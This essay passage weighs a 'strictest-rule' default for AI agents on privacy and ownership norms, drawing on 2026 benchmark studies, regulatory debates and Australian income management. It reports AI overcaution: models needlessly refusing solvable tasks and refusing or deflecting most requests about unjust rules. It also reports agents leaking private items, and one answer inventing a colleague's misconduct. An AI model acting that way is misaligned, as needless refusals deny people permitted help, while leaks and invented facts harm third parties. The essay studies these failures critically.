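Facebook's spoken descriptions of photos used to name friends for blind users, a useful service that relied on face recognition. In November 2021 the company announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The descriptions would still give the number of people in a photo but would no longer name them. Facebook cited public concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules from regulators.

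There were good reasons for the shutdown. A database of a billion faces is dangerous if it leaks or if a government demands it, and people can't change their faces afterwards, so *V* was large. But Facebook withdrew face recognition from everyone, including the more than a third of its daily users who had opted in. The descriptions also disclosed little, since a sighted person can usually see at once who is in a friend's photo. In contextual integrity terms, the descriptions mostly gave blind recipients information that sighted recipients of the same photo already had.

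Meta, formerly Facebook, started using face recognition again in 2024 to detect scam ads that use celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts, but neither use helps blind people learn who is in a photo.

### When low leakage comes from refusing

No published experiment appears to have tested a strictest-rule default directly. Three studies from 2026 tested existing models on related problems and give some idea of the downsides of different kinds of caution.

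Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, studied computer-use agents, which operate a person's email, calendar and other applications. They wrote 28 everyday requests by hand, then used an automated search with a language model to vary them into 117 scenarios. In each, a user asks for something ordinary, such as a status update for a colleague, and the agent can see both items the message must include and items it must not. They scored whether the agent shared everything needed, whether it leaked anything forbidden, and whether it refused.

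An agent that refused every task would have a perfect leakage score and be useless. Goel and Gurevych therefore also calculated the leakage rate among tasks that the agent didn't refuse:

leakage among attempted tasks = leakage / (1 − refusal rate)

The table shows five of the 15 agents. Their developers have since released newer models.

| Model | Shared everything needed | Leaked something | Refused | Leaked, among attempted tasks |
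|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had similar raw leakage, partly because GPT-5.4 refused two tasks in five. When GPT-5.4 did attempt a task, it leaked more than twice as often as Opus. Every scenario had an answer that shared what was needed and leaked nothing, so all of these refusals were needless by the benchmark's standards.

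Most agents instead shared too much, and 12 of the 15 leaked information in more than half of the scenarios. In a separate test with live applications, a user asked Opus 4.7 to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list for a status update. The agent sent all 12 items, including private ones about a vet and a plumber.

These figures are a decent argument for strictness in the scenarios tested, but a weaker one in ordinary use. If each leak does harm *V* and each task without all the needed items does harm *R*, refusing every task would do harm *R* per task, and would beat even Opus 4.7 if *V* were more than about six times *R*. In these scenarios, a developer who holds to the ratio of 20 should apparently prefer an agent that does nothing. However, Goel and Gurevych designed their search to find scenarios that tempt agents to leak, and they warn that the rates don't estimate what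 happens in ordinary use. An agent that refused everything would do the same harm on each ordinary task while preventing far fewer leaks.

Their attempts to reduce leakage are more useful for choosing a policy. On three models, they added instructions to the prompt, including one to name the recipient and the norms appropriate to that recipient before writing. Leakage among attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while the share of tasks where the draft included everything needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. They also tried a separate model that removed private-looking items from each finished draft without knowing the task's context. It cut raw leakage from 37.7% to 10.2%, slightly lower than the prompts achieved, but the share of tasks where the draft included everything needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

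The filter is the closer match to the strictest-rule default, because it withheld whatever might be private regardless of who would receive it. The comparison suggests that an agent can get most of the protection by working out which norm applies. However, it covers only three models, and Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that their labels for what an agent may share could differ across cultures. The agents also had to follow a single set of norms, whereas the default is meant for cases where people disagree about which set to use.

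### Refusing to help with unjust rules

*V* measures how bad it is to break a norm, and some norms aren't worth keeping. Suppose a community gives a husband control over his wife's wages. An agent that applies this norm would refuse to help her move her own pay to a new account without his consent. Breaking the norm wrongs nobody, so *V* is zero or less and no value of *p* could justify the refusal. The default gives the agent no way to notice this, because the agent checks only whether a rule exists.

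Current models already behave somewhat like this. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They used a language model to generate 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule, with 19 kinds of authority behind the rules, from national governments to landlords and families. In the control cases the rule was just. In the others, one of four things was wrong with enforcing it:

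- The authority had no right to impose it.
- Its content was indefensible, for example because it was arbitrary or obsolete.
- The authority applied it unfairly.
- The person had a compelling reason for an exception.

An automated check kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice at once. Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. A model that wasn't shown which system had written each reply then judged whether the reply helped, refused outright or deflected. A deflecting reply offered sympathy or alternatives but left the user unable to do what they had asked for help with.

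Models refused or deflected 75.4% of the requests about rules that didn't deserve obedience. The rate was still 59.6% after excluding requests for knowledge that other people could use to do harm, such as how to get past a security system. This lower figure is a fairer measure of needless refusal. The models did distinguish between just and unjust rules to some extent, since they helped with only 4.2% of the requests to get around just ones.

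Greater willingness to help did not make a model better at telling bad rules from good ones. Grok 4 had the highest rate of helping with requests about bad rules, 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade good ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with no more than 10.8% of requests about bad rules. Across the models, 57.5% of replies about bad rules discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, but many still declined to help. The true figure is probably lower than 57.5%, because human reviewers found that the judging model over-counted replies with such discussion.

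How bad these numbers are depends on how one judges deflection. Each request was for a way around the rule, so a reply that sent a tenant to a lawyer counted as a failure, though a cautious developer might call it good advice. The cases were also obvious ones. When reasonable people disagree about a rule, as they often do about property, models might do worse, or they might be right to hold back.

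The Oversight Board found that models asked about real governments were more likely to say people should not protest against restrictive ones, and ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that major models are likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. These findings concern political speech, which ownership norms don't cover, but a refusal there also lets the stricter authority's preference prevail.

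### Giving less away without refusing

Defenders of the default can reply that an agent can follow the strictest rule without refusing. An assistant asked for the neighbour's salary could instead give the usual pay range for that person's occupation. If less specific answers worked well, *R* would be small and most of the objections so far would be weak.

In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 792 scenarios in which an agent drafts a message for a user with something to hide. A typical user wants time off for a job interview and doesn't want the boss to know about the interview. The agent was given one of four instructions: reply without protecting the private facts, leave them out, replace them with something true but less specific, or replace them with a plausible invention. A simulated recipient asked two follow-up questions, and another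 model then tried to guess the private facts from the conversation.

The leak score is 1 for an exact guess and 0.5 for the right general category. Usefulness combines whether the message achieved its goal and whether it satisfied the recipient. The overall score is

(1 − leak score) × usefulness

The table gives averages over seven models.

| Instruction | Leak score | Usefulness | Overall score | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up questions |
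|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
| Leave it out | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
| Be less specific | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.664 | 11.8 points |
| Invent a substitute | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.764 | 3.9 points |

Giving less specific answers ranked last, below using no protection at all. Xiao and colleagues explain that vague replies sound evasive, which prompts more questions, and that models then gradually reveal the truth. For example, a partner who knows about someone's regular hospital appointments will see through the reply "a health matter".

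The ranking depends partly on how the overall score weighs privacy against usefulness. Less specific answers leaked less than unprotected ones, and answers that left the facts out leaked least. Someone who thinks a leak is 20 times as bad as an unhelpful message would choose to leave the facts out. The study therefore supports the defender's general point, since an agent that omits a fact can still write a fairly useful message. It gives much less support to protecting privacy by making answers vague.

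Inventing a substitute scored best, but it requires the agent to lie. Xiao and colleagues call this "disclosure management" and compare it to telling a manager about a personal appointment instead of a therapy session. They would allow it only for facts about the user, and never where the recipient needs the true value, as a doctor does. In one of their own examples, however, a user's partner asks about a colleague, James Peterson, who broke confidentiality rules, and the agent replies that it was actually Michael Torres. This invents a fact about other people, and if the firm employs a Michael Torres, it accuses him falsely. The method would be no better for the neighbour's salary, because the user would get a false figure and have no reason to doubt it.

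The scenarios are also based on American privacy norms, and they concern users protecting their own secrets. When a user asks about a neighbour, the assistant is instead protecting a third party from that user, who can keep asking as long as they like.

It is harder to make a physical thing less specific than a fact, but a robot can sometimes offer a substitute. It could give the cousin food that belongs to the whole household, or fix the loose shelf itself with tools it has permission to use. Under the default, though, each substitute has to pass the same test as the original act. A pay range for the neighbour's occupation still suggests what the neighbour earns, so if any community on the list forbids speculating about a neighbour's income, the assistant has to withhold the range as well.

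## Imposing one region's norms on people elsewhere

The strictest-rule default causes needless refusals, mostly for people whose own communities would have allowed the act. Besides the inconvenience, these people can object that they are bound by a rule made in a place where they have no vote. The default also overrides the norms of communities that permit or require sharing whenever another community on the list forbids it.

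Applying the strictest rule everywhere gives each community whose rules are included a veto, so a community that wants an act allowed needs all the others to agree. If a country repeals a restriction after years of debate, AI agents there will still follow it as long as one other included country keeps it.

Whose norms are imposed on whom depends on which places the agent draws the strictest rule from. If it considers only the firm's main markets, the rules of a few large and mostly rich places apply to everyone else. If it considers the whole world, people in Munich are also bound by prohibitions from places they may never have heard of.

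### Votes, fit and costs

Suppose the cousin's family buys the same robot for their house. Everyone there agrees that relatives may take tools without asking, but the robot refuses to hand them over because a community elsewhere forbids the practice. The family has three complaints.

When AI agents apply one community's strict rule everywhere, people in other communities can object that they had no say in it, even if the rule is excellent. They can also object that it doesn't suit their lives, even if they voted on it and lost. A strict ownership rule, for example, makes more sense where most households own a drill than where a whole street shares one. Finally, the rule burdens them for a protection they gain little from, while people in the strict community lose nothing because they would have had the same rule anyway.

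A defender of the strictest rule can fairly say that hardly anyone votes on how a foreign company designs its products, and that a permissive default would also impose a norm on owners who expect guests to ask permission. These points excuse having some default, but they don't explain why the same communities should have their norms overridden each time.

### The charge of regulatory imperialism

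*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* makes a harsh version of these complaints. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, and its Center for Data Innovation published it in January 2026. The paper calls the spread of the GDPR and later EU digital laws "regulatory imperialism", because countries adopt the rules to keep access to the EU market but have no part in writing them. One of its examples is the adequacy decision, by which the European Commission declares another country's data protection good enough for personal data to flow there freely. ITIF counted 16 such decisions as of July 2025, and only those for Argentina and Uruguay concerned the Global South. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had passed laws resembling the GDPR without receiving one.

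ITIF favours flexible rules that leave room for innovation and argues that the EU's digital laws harm Europe as well, so it would presumably oppose the same laws in Kenya even if Kenyans had voted for them.

Much of ITIF's evidence on costs is weak. It says that restrictions on data flows cut gross output by 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. These figures come from its own earlier study. The GDPR began to apply only in May 2018, so it can explain very little of the fall. Other figures, such as an 8.1% drop in profits, concern European firms. To show what poorer countries could lose, ITIF cites estimates from Google, Amazon's cloud division and Meta, including one that the metaverse could affect Indonesia's economy by almost 2.5% of GDP.

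There is better evidence that imported privacy rules fit poorly. Kenya's data protection authority reported that it lacked 76% of the resources it needed for its 2022–2025 plan. Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and fined nobody, which suggests that the law there mostly produced paperwork. ITIF also cites research by Renan Gadoni Canaan on Brazil, where the number of Western firms selling privacy technology rose from none to 17 in 2021, compared with four Brazilian firms. This partly supports the complaint about who pays and who gains, but the number of firms doesn't measure any privacy Brazilians may have gained.

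If an AI agent applied another region's rule, the rule would fit badly even where the local regulator lacks the money to enforce it, because the agent would apply it in every conversation. The agent might apply it more strictly than the country that made it, where officials and neighbours can overlook small breaches.

ITIF mostly describes governments that copy laws, which they can decline to do. ITIF itself says that South Africa and India have chosen not to adopt rules like those in the EU's AI Act. Under the default, that choice would make no difference, because an agent used in Johannesburg would still follow the EU's rule whenever the EU was on its list. The charge of imperialism therefore arguably fits the default better than the EU.

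### Bradford's defence

Bradford rejects the idea that the EU coerces anyone. In her view, the legitimacy of EU regulation depends on whether governments, companies and consumers embrace the values behind it. Foreign governments are comfortable copying EU rules only because their own citizens see the EU as a good example. She adds that the rules are generally well thought out, and that a country with fewer skilled officials can benefit from borrowing a detailed law from a better-resourced legislator.

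This defence is reasonable where people outside the EU have a real choice. For example, the dating services that promised GDPR-style protection everywhere were probably responding to customers who wanted it. But a company can approve of a rule that its users dislike, and the strictest-rule default doesn't give anyone outside the strict community a chance to accept or reject the rule. Users who object have a little influence because they can buy another company's agent. The cousin doesn't have that option, because he didn't choose the owner's robot.

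### Strict rules that are bad rules

Acceptance also matters because some strict rules are bad. Frankenreiter points out in ProMarket that a company's cost of treating customers differently doesn't depend on whether a rule is good, so the same pressure that brings Americans better privacy could lead businesses to censor speech. Even a well-meant rule would apply to people who prefer less protection in return for lower prices or earlier access to new features.

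The danger of imposing one region's norms on people elsewhere seems limited for firms. Frankenreiter found that they rarely adopt one region's rules worldwide, and technology companies refuse to apply China's speech rules worldwide. An agent that follows the strictest rule in the world lacks both safeguards, because it applies that rule everywhere and doesn't reject it as a firm might.

Suppose a government makes it a crime to reveal what ministers own and calls this a privacy law. A reporter in another country asks an assistant to list her own ministers' properties from a public land register, and the assistant refuses because it applies the strictest rule everywhere. The government that passed the law may not have intended this, but once governments noticed how agents behaved, they could write privacy laws to hinder critics abroad. The main-markets version offers fewer opportunities for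 this because it follows the laws of fewer legislatures, but a developer with a large market under an authoritarian government would still have the problem.

It seems sensible for the developer to leave repressive laws off the list, but someone would have to decide which laws are repressive. The agent's default would then depend on that person's judgment as well as on how strict each rule is.

A rule can also do harm abroad without being repressive. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the spread of the AI Act could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. The EU can't pass a law simply because it protects fundamental rights, so it relied on its power to regulate the single market and modelled the Act on product safety law. That kind of law defines risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. The formula works for a faulty toaster, but less well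 for harms that build up from many minor practices or can't be quantified.

Most other countries lack the EU's constitutional limits, so they could protect rights directly. If they copy the AI Act, they also inherit its gaps. Companies and the public may also assume that a product that meets a famously strict European standard must respect people's rights. Almada and Radu predicted this before the Act became law, and they didn't measure its effects.

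Their argument applies only partly to the default. An agent that followed every country's rules would also follow the ones that protect rights better, so the AI Act couldn't displace them. The main-markets version, though, would leave out a small country's better law. Users there might still believe they had the best protection available, because the developer had promised them the strictest rule.

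### Income management in the Northern Territory

Australia has deliberately protected individuals' control over their money from a local norm of sharing, and researchers have measured the results. In 2007 its government began restricting how Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory could spend their welfare payments. This policy, called income management, was part of an emergency response to concerns about child sexual abuse, alcohol and violence in Indigenous communities.

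*Evaluating New Income Management in the Northern Territory* (Bray, Gray and colleagues, 2014) describes income management, a policy that restricted how people could spend their welfare payments. The first version covered everyone on income support in 73 Indigenous communities and some other places, and Australia had to suspend its Racial Discrimination Act to introduce it. A new version in 2010 covered the whole Territory and didn't single out any race, but 90% of the 18,300 people on it in December 2013 were Indigenous. The government usually set aside half of a person's payment. Most people spent that half mainly with a debit card called the BasicsCard, which worked only at approved shops. They couldn't use the card to buy alcohol, tobacco or pornography, to gamble, or to withdraw cash.

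The law's stated aims were to direct welfare money to priority needs, leave less of it for the prohibited goods, and make it less likely that recipients "will be subject to harassment and abuse". The last aim partly concerned demand sharing. A relative has less reason to press someone for cash if that person can't withdraw it.

In *A genealogy of 'demand sharing'*, a chapter of *Ethnography & the Production of Anthropological Knowledge* (2011), the anthropologist Jon Altman traces how Peterson's term moved from anthropology into public policy and criticizes how politicians used it. People used the term to explain why Aboriginal individuals and households lacked control over their resources, and this explanation helped to justify the state's control of their welfare income. A developer could repeat this with a database of norms by recording that a community shares on demand and then treating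 the custom as something its members need protection from.

Bray and colleagues evaluated the scheme for the government between 2010 and 2014. They surveyed about 1,100 people in 2011 and again in 2013, including a control group from elsewhere, and compared the answers with official records and shop sales. They found no substantive evidence that the scheme had achieved significant change in its main objectives. Sales of fruit, vegetables and tobacco showed no effect. Harassment for money hadn't fallen across communities, and people who reported less of it also tended to ask others for money more. Many participants had become more dependent on welfare.

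The card didn't stop people from sharing, either. At least a third of those surveyed said that they or their relatives swapped cards, shared them or let others use them. This was much more common outside the towns.

Many people affected nevertheless supported the scheme. Among Indigenous people required to take part, 45.4% wanted to stay on it and 41.2% wanted to leave. Among volunteers, almost all of them Indigenous, 80% wanted to stay. They said it made their money easier to manage, and some people, especially in remote places, valued the card as a bank account without fees. The Australian government's Department of Social Services (2014) called the findings mixed, and noted that many people reported less humbugging (pressure to hand over money, often from relatives) and some felt safer.

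Some participants seem to have wanted a way to turn relatives down without saying no themselves, so this was not a case of outsiders imposing individual control on people who all preferred to share. An agent that always refuses could do this for them. But the compulsory scheme also kept in people who wanted to leave. Spending patterns improved only among the volunteers, who ran out of money for food slightly less often. They had chosen the card, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that it would suit anyone else. Bray and colleagues also warn that people can like a programme that doesn't work.

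The compulsory scheme still exists. In September 2026, the advocacy group The Antipoverty Centre complained in *Labor rewrites history on cashless welfare* that the Labor government had broken its promise to end it.

The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. A robot that won't lend a drill interferes much less with someone's life than a government that controls half their income. But Australian governments answer to Australian voters, including Aboriginal ones, while a developer doesn't answer to voters anywhere.

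### Uniform judgments without a strict rule

A developer could abandon the default, let a model judge each case, and still impose one set of norms on everybody. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 ownership disputes to 108 participants recruited in China and to 24 configurations of language models from several developers. In one dispute, someone forges a sword from another person's iron. Each respondent divided 100 points among the people with a claim, giving more points for stronger claims.

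The similarity of two answers is the share of points they assign the same way. For example, if one person gives a tent entirely to the partner who bought it and another splits it 70 to 30 in the buyer's favour, the similarity is 0.70.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to others in the same group | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| How evenly an answer divides ownership (0 = all to one person, 1 = equal shares) | 0.51 | 0.79 |
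| Disputes with one shared judgment | 18 | 28 |
| Disputes with distinct groups of opinion | 14 | 5 |
| Disputes with scattered answers | 10 | 9 |

The average similarity between a person and a model was 0.70, the same as between two people. A developer who checked only that average would conclude that the models represented people well and miss the difference in variety.

In the sword dispute, one group of people gave the maker about 14 points and a larger group gave about 70. The models agreed on 70, matching the larger group. In another dispute, over a couple's shared tent, one group split it almost equally and another gave all of it to the partner who had bought it. The models settled on 70 points for the buyer. An agent that acted on this answer would hold both groups to a compromise that neither had chosen.

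The details also affected the models' ratings differently from people's. When the material was gold instead of grass, people gave the maker 43 fewer points, while the models gave only 21 fewer. So a model's ratings can match people's for one object and differ for another.

This weakens the argument that dissatisfied users can switch to another company's agent, since that agent may well make the same judgment. But these were the models' default answers, and Xiao and colleagues suggest testing whether asking for a particular perspective would bring out the missing views.

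The study doesn't show whether models are too strict. Respondents said how strongly a thing belonged to each person, not who could borrow it or whether an agent should hand it over. An agent that treats the tent as jointly owned might ask both partners before lending it, or might let either one lend it. Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether models act on the answers they give.

All the participants came from China, so the study can't show how regions differ, but it does show how much people within one country can disagree. If an agent's list had a single entry for China, that entry would conflict with what one of the two groups thought about the sword.

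### Can people waive the extra protection?

Defenders of the default can reply that extra protection harms nobody, because anyone who doesn't want it can waive it. This is true of some privacy rights, such as the right to download one's own data, which people can ignore. It is also true of a setting that stops an assistant from sharing the user's location, if the user can easily turn it off.

The reply fails when the agent protects one person by refusing another. A user who asks about a neighbour's salary can't waive the neighbour's privacy, and the neighbour probably doesn't know that anyone has asked. The refusal might still be right, but it does some harm. The problem is worse when the person refused has a claim of their own. The cousin can't waive the owner's protection, and if he gives up his own claim to the drill, he loses the argument. Similarly, a caller who asks the Swedish tax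 agency for a public document isn't helped by another person's option to waive secrecy.

People who are allowed to waive a protection may still find it difficult to do so in practice. Income management allowed exemptions, and Bray and colleagues modelled the application rate and the success rate for people with dependent children. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share who obtained an exemption.

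| People with dependent children | Applied | Succeeded, among applicants | Obtained an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Indigenous, in Darwin and Alice Springs | 74.3% | 80.2% | 60% |
| Indigenous, in Darwin and Alice Springs | 54.3% | 51.3% | 28% |
| Indigenous, elsewhere in the Territory | 25.3% | 18.4% | 5% |

These exemptions were much harder to get than a change of settings because they required evidence, such as proof of school attendance and health checks. But applicants also had to deal with a central office by phone, and some had trouble getting an interpreter. People who use an AI agent in a language it handles badly could have similar trouble finding and changing a setting. If so, the people whose norms differ most from the default could be the least able to opt out of it.

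The default also undermines waivers, just as it overrides an owner who agrees to lend a drill. A protection that nobody can waive is stricter than one that people can, so the agent would have to ignore a waiver whenever any community on its list did not recognise it. Anyone who relies on waivers to defend the default therefore has to exempt them from it, letting the protected person's wishes override the strictest rule.

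## Narrower rules that keep some of the protection

A developer can drop the strictest-rule default and keep some of its caution. An agent could consult fewer communities, start out strict and relax as it learns more, be strict only about irreversible acts, or ask the person whose drill or salary it is. These designs need different knowledge, some of which is much easier for agents to get.

### Applying the strictest rule only among linked places

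In the drill example, an agent using the linked-places version of the default would look up the rules of the household's country, and probably the cousin's, and do only what both allow. It might also look up the rules of the robot maker's country, depending on which connections count. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system could consult a regularly updated database of each jurisdiction's law while it works, or be given instructions that include rules for choosing a jurisdiction. Researchers would then have to test whether systems choose correctly in practice.

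The database would need many entries even for one place. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, tested an agent that checks texts against the law in Canada and Quebec. They gave it thirteen legal instruments, including international treaties, federal and provincial laws, and documents from one city, Trois-Rivières. The agent correctly separated the compliant texts from the others.

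An agent also has to match rules that do the same job in different laws before it can tell which is stricter. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used a language model to extract 150 provisions from eleven legal instruments in four jurisdictions, and grouped them by function, so that the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary appears beside Hong Kong's. Such matching seems manageable for written privacy law, but customs about lending drills have no official text for a model to read.

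Missing facts about the case may be a bigger problem than missing law. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) examined 628 test cases about the GDPR and 600 about the EU's AI Act, and found that nearly all lacked some fact that could change the answer. In one example, a person agrees to ChatGPT's terms of use. Most models would call the consent valid, but it isn't if the person is a child under 13 in the EU whose guardian hasn't authorised it. The paper's method lets a model answer "not sure" about each provision, which shows where facts are missing. But it doesn't handle conflicts between regulations, as an agent comparing the rules of several places would have to.

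The linked-places version also ties norms to territories, but people take many social norms with them when they move. If the cousin's family emigrated 20 years ago, its customs about borrowing may match those of neither its old country nor its new one.

### Starting strict and relaxing later

An agent that doesn't yet know where anyone is could start with the strictest rule among all the communities they might be in, then remove communities from the list as it learns more. Each community's rules can only prohibit acts, so shortening the list never forces the agent to withdraw an option, provided its information is right. If each community independently prohibits 2% of acts, cutting the list from 100 communities to three raises the share of permitted acts from about 13% to 94%.

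Learning about a relationship shows which part of a community's rule applies, but leaves the list unchanged. Many families would lend tools to a cousin but never to a stranger, so a robot that recognises the borrower as a cousin can ignore a ban on lending to strangers.

In the income case, the assistant would decline at first. If it learned that the user and the neighbour both lived in Norway, it could direct the user to the official list, which logs searches. In the original example, it learns that both live where income is confidential, so it keeps declining.

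This design gives people a reason to lie. A user who wants to know a neighbour's salary can claim to live in Norway. Acting on such claims without checking them can do harm. The robot built by Tan and colleagues refused to discard one person's object at another's request, but threw it away when the second person claimed to be the sole owner.

Checking such claims requires personal data. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent shouldn't collect data such as a user's location unless the task requires it. Under a rule that relaxes by location, a great many tasks would require it, so a rule meant to protect privacy would give agents a standing reason to track people.

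While the list of communities is still long, it probably includes at least one that requires sharing what another forbids sharing. The agent would have to ignore duties to share until the list was short, which would favor owners in the meantime.

### Being strict only about irreversible acts

In the third design, the agent applies the strictest rule if nobody could undo the act, and otherwise goes ahead. The agent needs to know less about the place where it is acting, but more about the consequences of the act.

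Kochar and colleagues propose something similar for users' own affairs. A user sorts an agent's tasks into tiers, for example by how sensitive the data are or how serious or reversible the consequences are. In one of their prototypes, an agent booking a weekend trip searches for flights, holds a hotel room, buys a non-refundable ticket and sends passport details to the airline. The user decides which kinds of step it may take without asking. If the user isn't there to decide, the agent postpones the decision or declines the task.

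This design gives a slightly absurd result in the cousin's case. The robot won't give the cousin the leftovers, because eating them can't be undone, but it hands over a drill worth far more. Whether an act can be reversed is a separate question from how much harm it does, which is presumably why Kochar and colleagues list the two separately.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree, since the cousin might break or lose the drill. If one loan in 50 ends that way and a new drill costs $150, the expected loss is $3 per loan, which may well be less than the leftovers are worth. Even if the cousin returns the drill, the owner may still resent that the robot lent it without asking.

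The design mostly helps with physical things and does very little to relax privacy norms. An agent can sometimes withdraw access to a document before anyone opens it, but most disclosures are permanent. Agents would therefore still have to follow the strictest version of nearly every privacy norm, with all the drawbacks that brings.

A refusal can also be irreversible. If the cousin is leaving in an hour, the robot's decision to keep the drill is final for this visit. An agent that checks only its actions for irreversible effects will miss this.

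### Asking the owner or the person affected

An agent that asks the person concerned needs to know very little about communities, because that person's answer replaces a general norm. The agent still has to identify the right person, reach them, and be reasonably sure that the answer is theirs.

Finding the right person can take many questions. Hashimoto and colleagues tested their system in a simulated home with a father, a mother, a son and 34 objects, with seven days of household activity. The system needed about 28 questions, and without them its accuracy fell from 99% to 57%. An older system that also asks questions needed only about 20, but got 67% of the objects right. Information about the family's roles and habits reduced the number of questions only modestly. The household has to answer most of the questions only once, because the robot remembers the answers.

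These questions only establish ownership. If the robot also asked whether it could lend each of the 34 objects and whether it could discard each one, with separate answers for relatives and strangers, it would have to ask 136 more questions. It needs to generalise from a few answers, as Tan and colleagues' robot did.

That robot could learn rules specific to one owner, such as never picking up a certain person's things. In a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners, Tan and colleagues told it the permissions for a quarter of the blocks. The rules it learned predicted 79% of permissions correctly, compared with 58% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When they told it to throw away everything it was permitted to, it made about six mistakes, while a robot without rules would have made 15. But someone has to be present to correct each mistake, and the drill's owner is on a plane.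 Tan and colleagues also left borrowing, owners' duties and conflicts between norms for future work, so their robot had no way to represent a cousin's claim to the drill.

A robot can ask fewer questions by watching people instead, but watching intrudes on their privacy. The robot built by Huber and colleagues recognises people by their faces and bodies so that it can connect each person with the objects they use. It stores numerical descriptions instead of raw images, but these can still identify people, so Huber and colleagues obtained consent from everyone in their study. A visiting cousin has not consented, so a robot that learns ownership norms this way may break a privacy norm.

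If the assistant asks the neighbour for permission to reveal their salary, the neighbour learns that somebody wanted to know it. Some people would welcome knowing this, as Norway's search log suggests, but the user might not want the neighbour to know, so the assistant would have to warn the user before asking.

People may also stop thinking about their answers. Kochar and colleagues describe this problem with online privacy notices, where badly designed choices train users to agree without thinking. An owner whom the robot messages every time a guest opens a cupboard might soon approve everything. It would be better for the robot to ask some questions in advance, at a convenient time. An owner who had told the robot last month that relatives may borrow tools wouldn't need to answer from the plane.

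### The designs compared

The table assumes that nobody has given the robot advance instructions. The last column covers the harder version, in which the cousin's community requires people to share food and tools on request and treats a delay as a refusal.

| Design | Leftovers and drill | Neighbour's income | If the cousin's community requires sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule among linked places | keeps both | declines | fails: no act satisfies both communities |
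| Start strict, then relax | keeps both, because the owner's norm still applies once the facts are known | declines, but would point to the official list if both people lived in Norway | fails once the robot knows that both communities are involved |
| Strict only about irreversible acts | keeps the leftovers, lends the drill | declines | lends the drill and breaks the owner's rule; fails for the leftovers |
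| Ask the owner or person affected | messages the owner and keeps both until there is a reply | asks the neighbour if the user agrees, otherwise declines | follows the owner's answer, but breaks the cousin's rule while it waits |

All the designs protect the neighbour's salary, so the choice between them matters more for things than for information. In the ordinary drill case, a robot using three of the four would leave the drill in the cupboard, as it would under the strictest-rule default. The designs improve on that default when the owner's own norm is permissive. In the cousin's family home, a robot using any of them could lend a drill quite easily, while one using the default would still refuse because of a rule on another continent.

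None of the designs removes the conflict between a duty to share and an exclusive right. Asking the owner comes closest because it leaves the decision to the person who, in the cousin's eyes, owes him the drill. If the owner says no, the cousin's complaint is at least against a relative rather than a machine. But the owner still has the final say, a right the cousin's community would dispute.

### What models know about local norms

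The first two designs depend on knowing what particular communities allow. The strictest-rule default depends on knowing every community's rule, because an agent must know that no community forbids an act before permitting it.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how much of this knowledge models have. It used a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 (very inappropriate) to 2.5 (very appropriate). Each scenario paired one of 15 everyday behaviours with one of 10 situations. Four models estimated the average rating of each scenario in each society.

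| Model | Size of differences between societies (survey = 1) | Correlation with the survey across societies | Average error in the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | −0.44 |

The models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Their estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter, as the low correlations show (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Multiplying the first two columns roughly gives the combined effect. If people in one society rate an act one point below the international average, a model's estimate for that society will typically be only 0.10 to 0.16 points below the model's own average.

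This is especially bad for the strictest-rule default, which depends on the most extreme communities. The negative errors in the last column mean that models also rated acts as less acceptable than the survey's respondents did. An agent relying on these estimates could overlook a strict community and still refuse acts that people elsewhere accept.

Prompting in the survey's language reduced the problem without removing it. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model recovered the difference between their answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. When a prompt named no society, the models' ratings mostly resembled their own estimates for the United States. An agent that hasn't yet identified its location might therefore apply something like its model's estimate of American manners.

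The survey is an imperfect standard for judging the models because its samples weren't representative. On average, 70% of each society's respondents were students, although their answers were almost identical to those of the full samples. None of the four models is its developer's newest. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. The study didn't report on customs about borrowing a drill, which seem more like those for ordinary behaviour.

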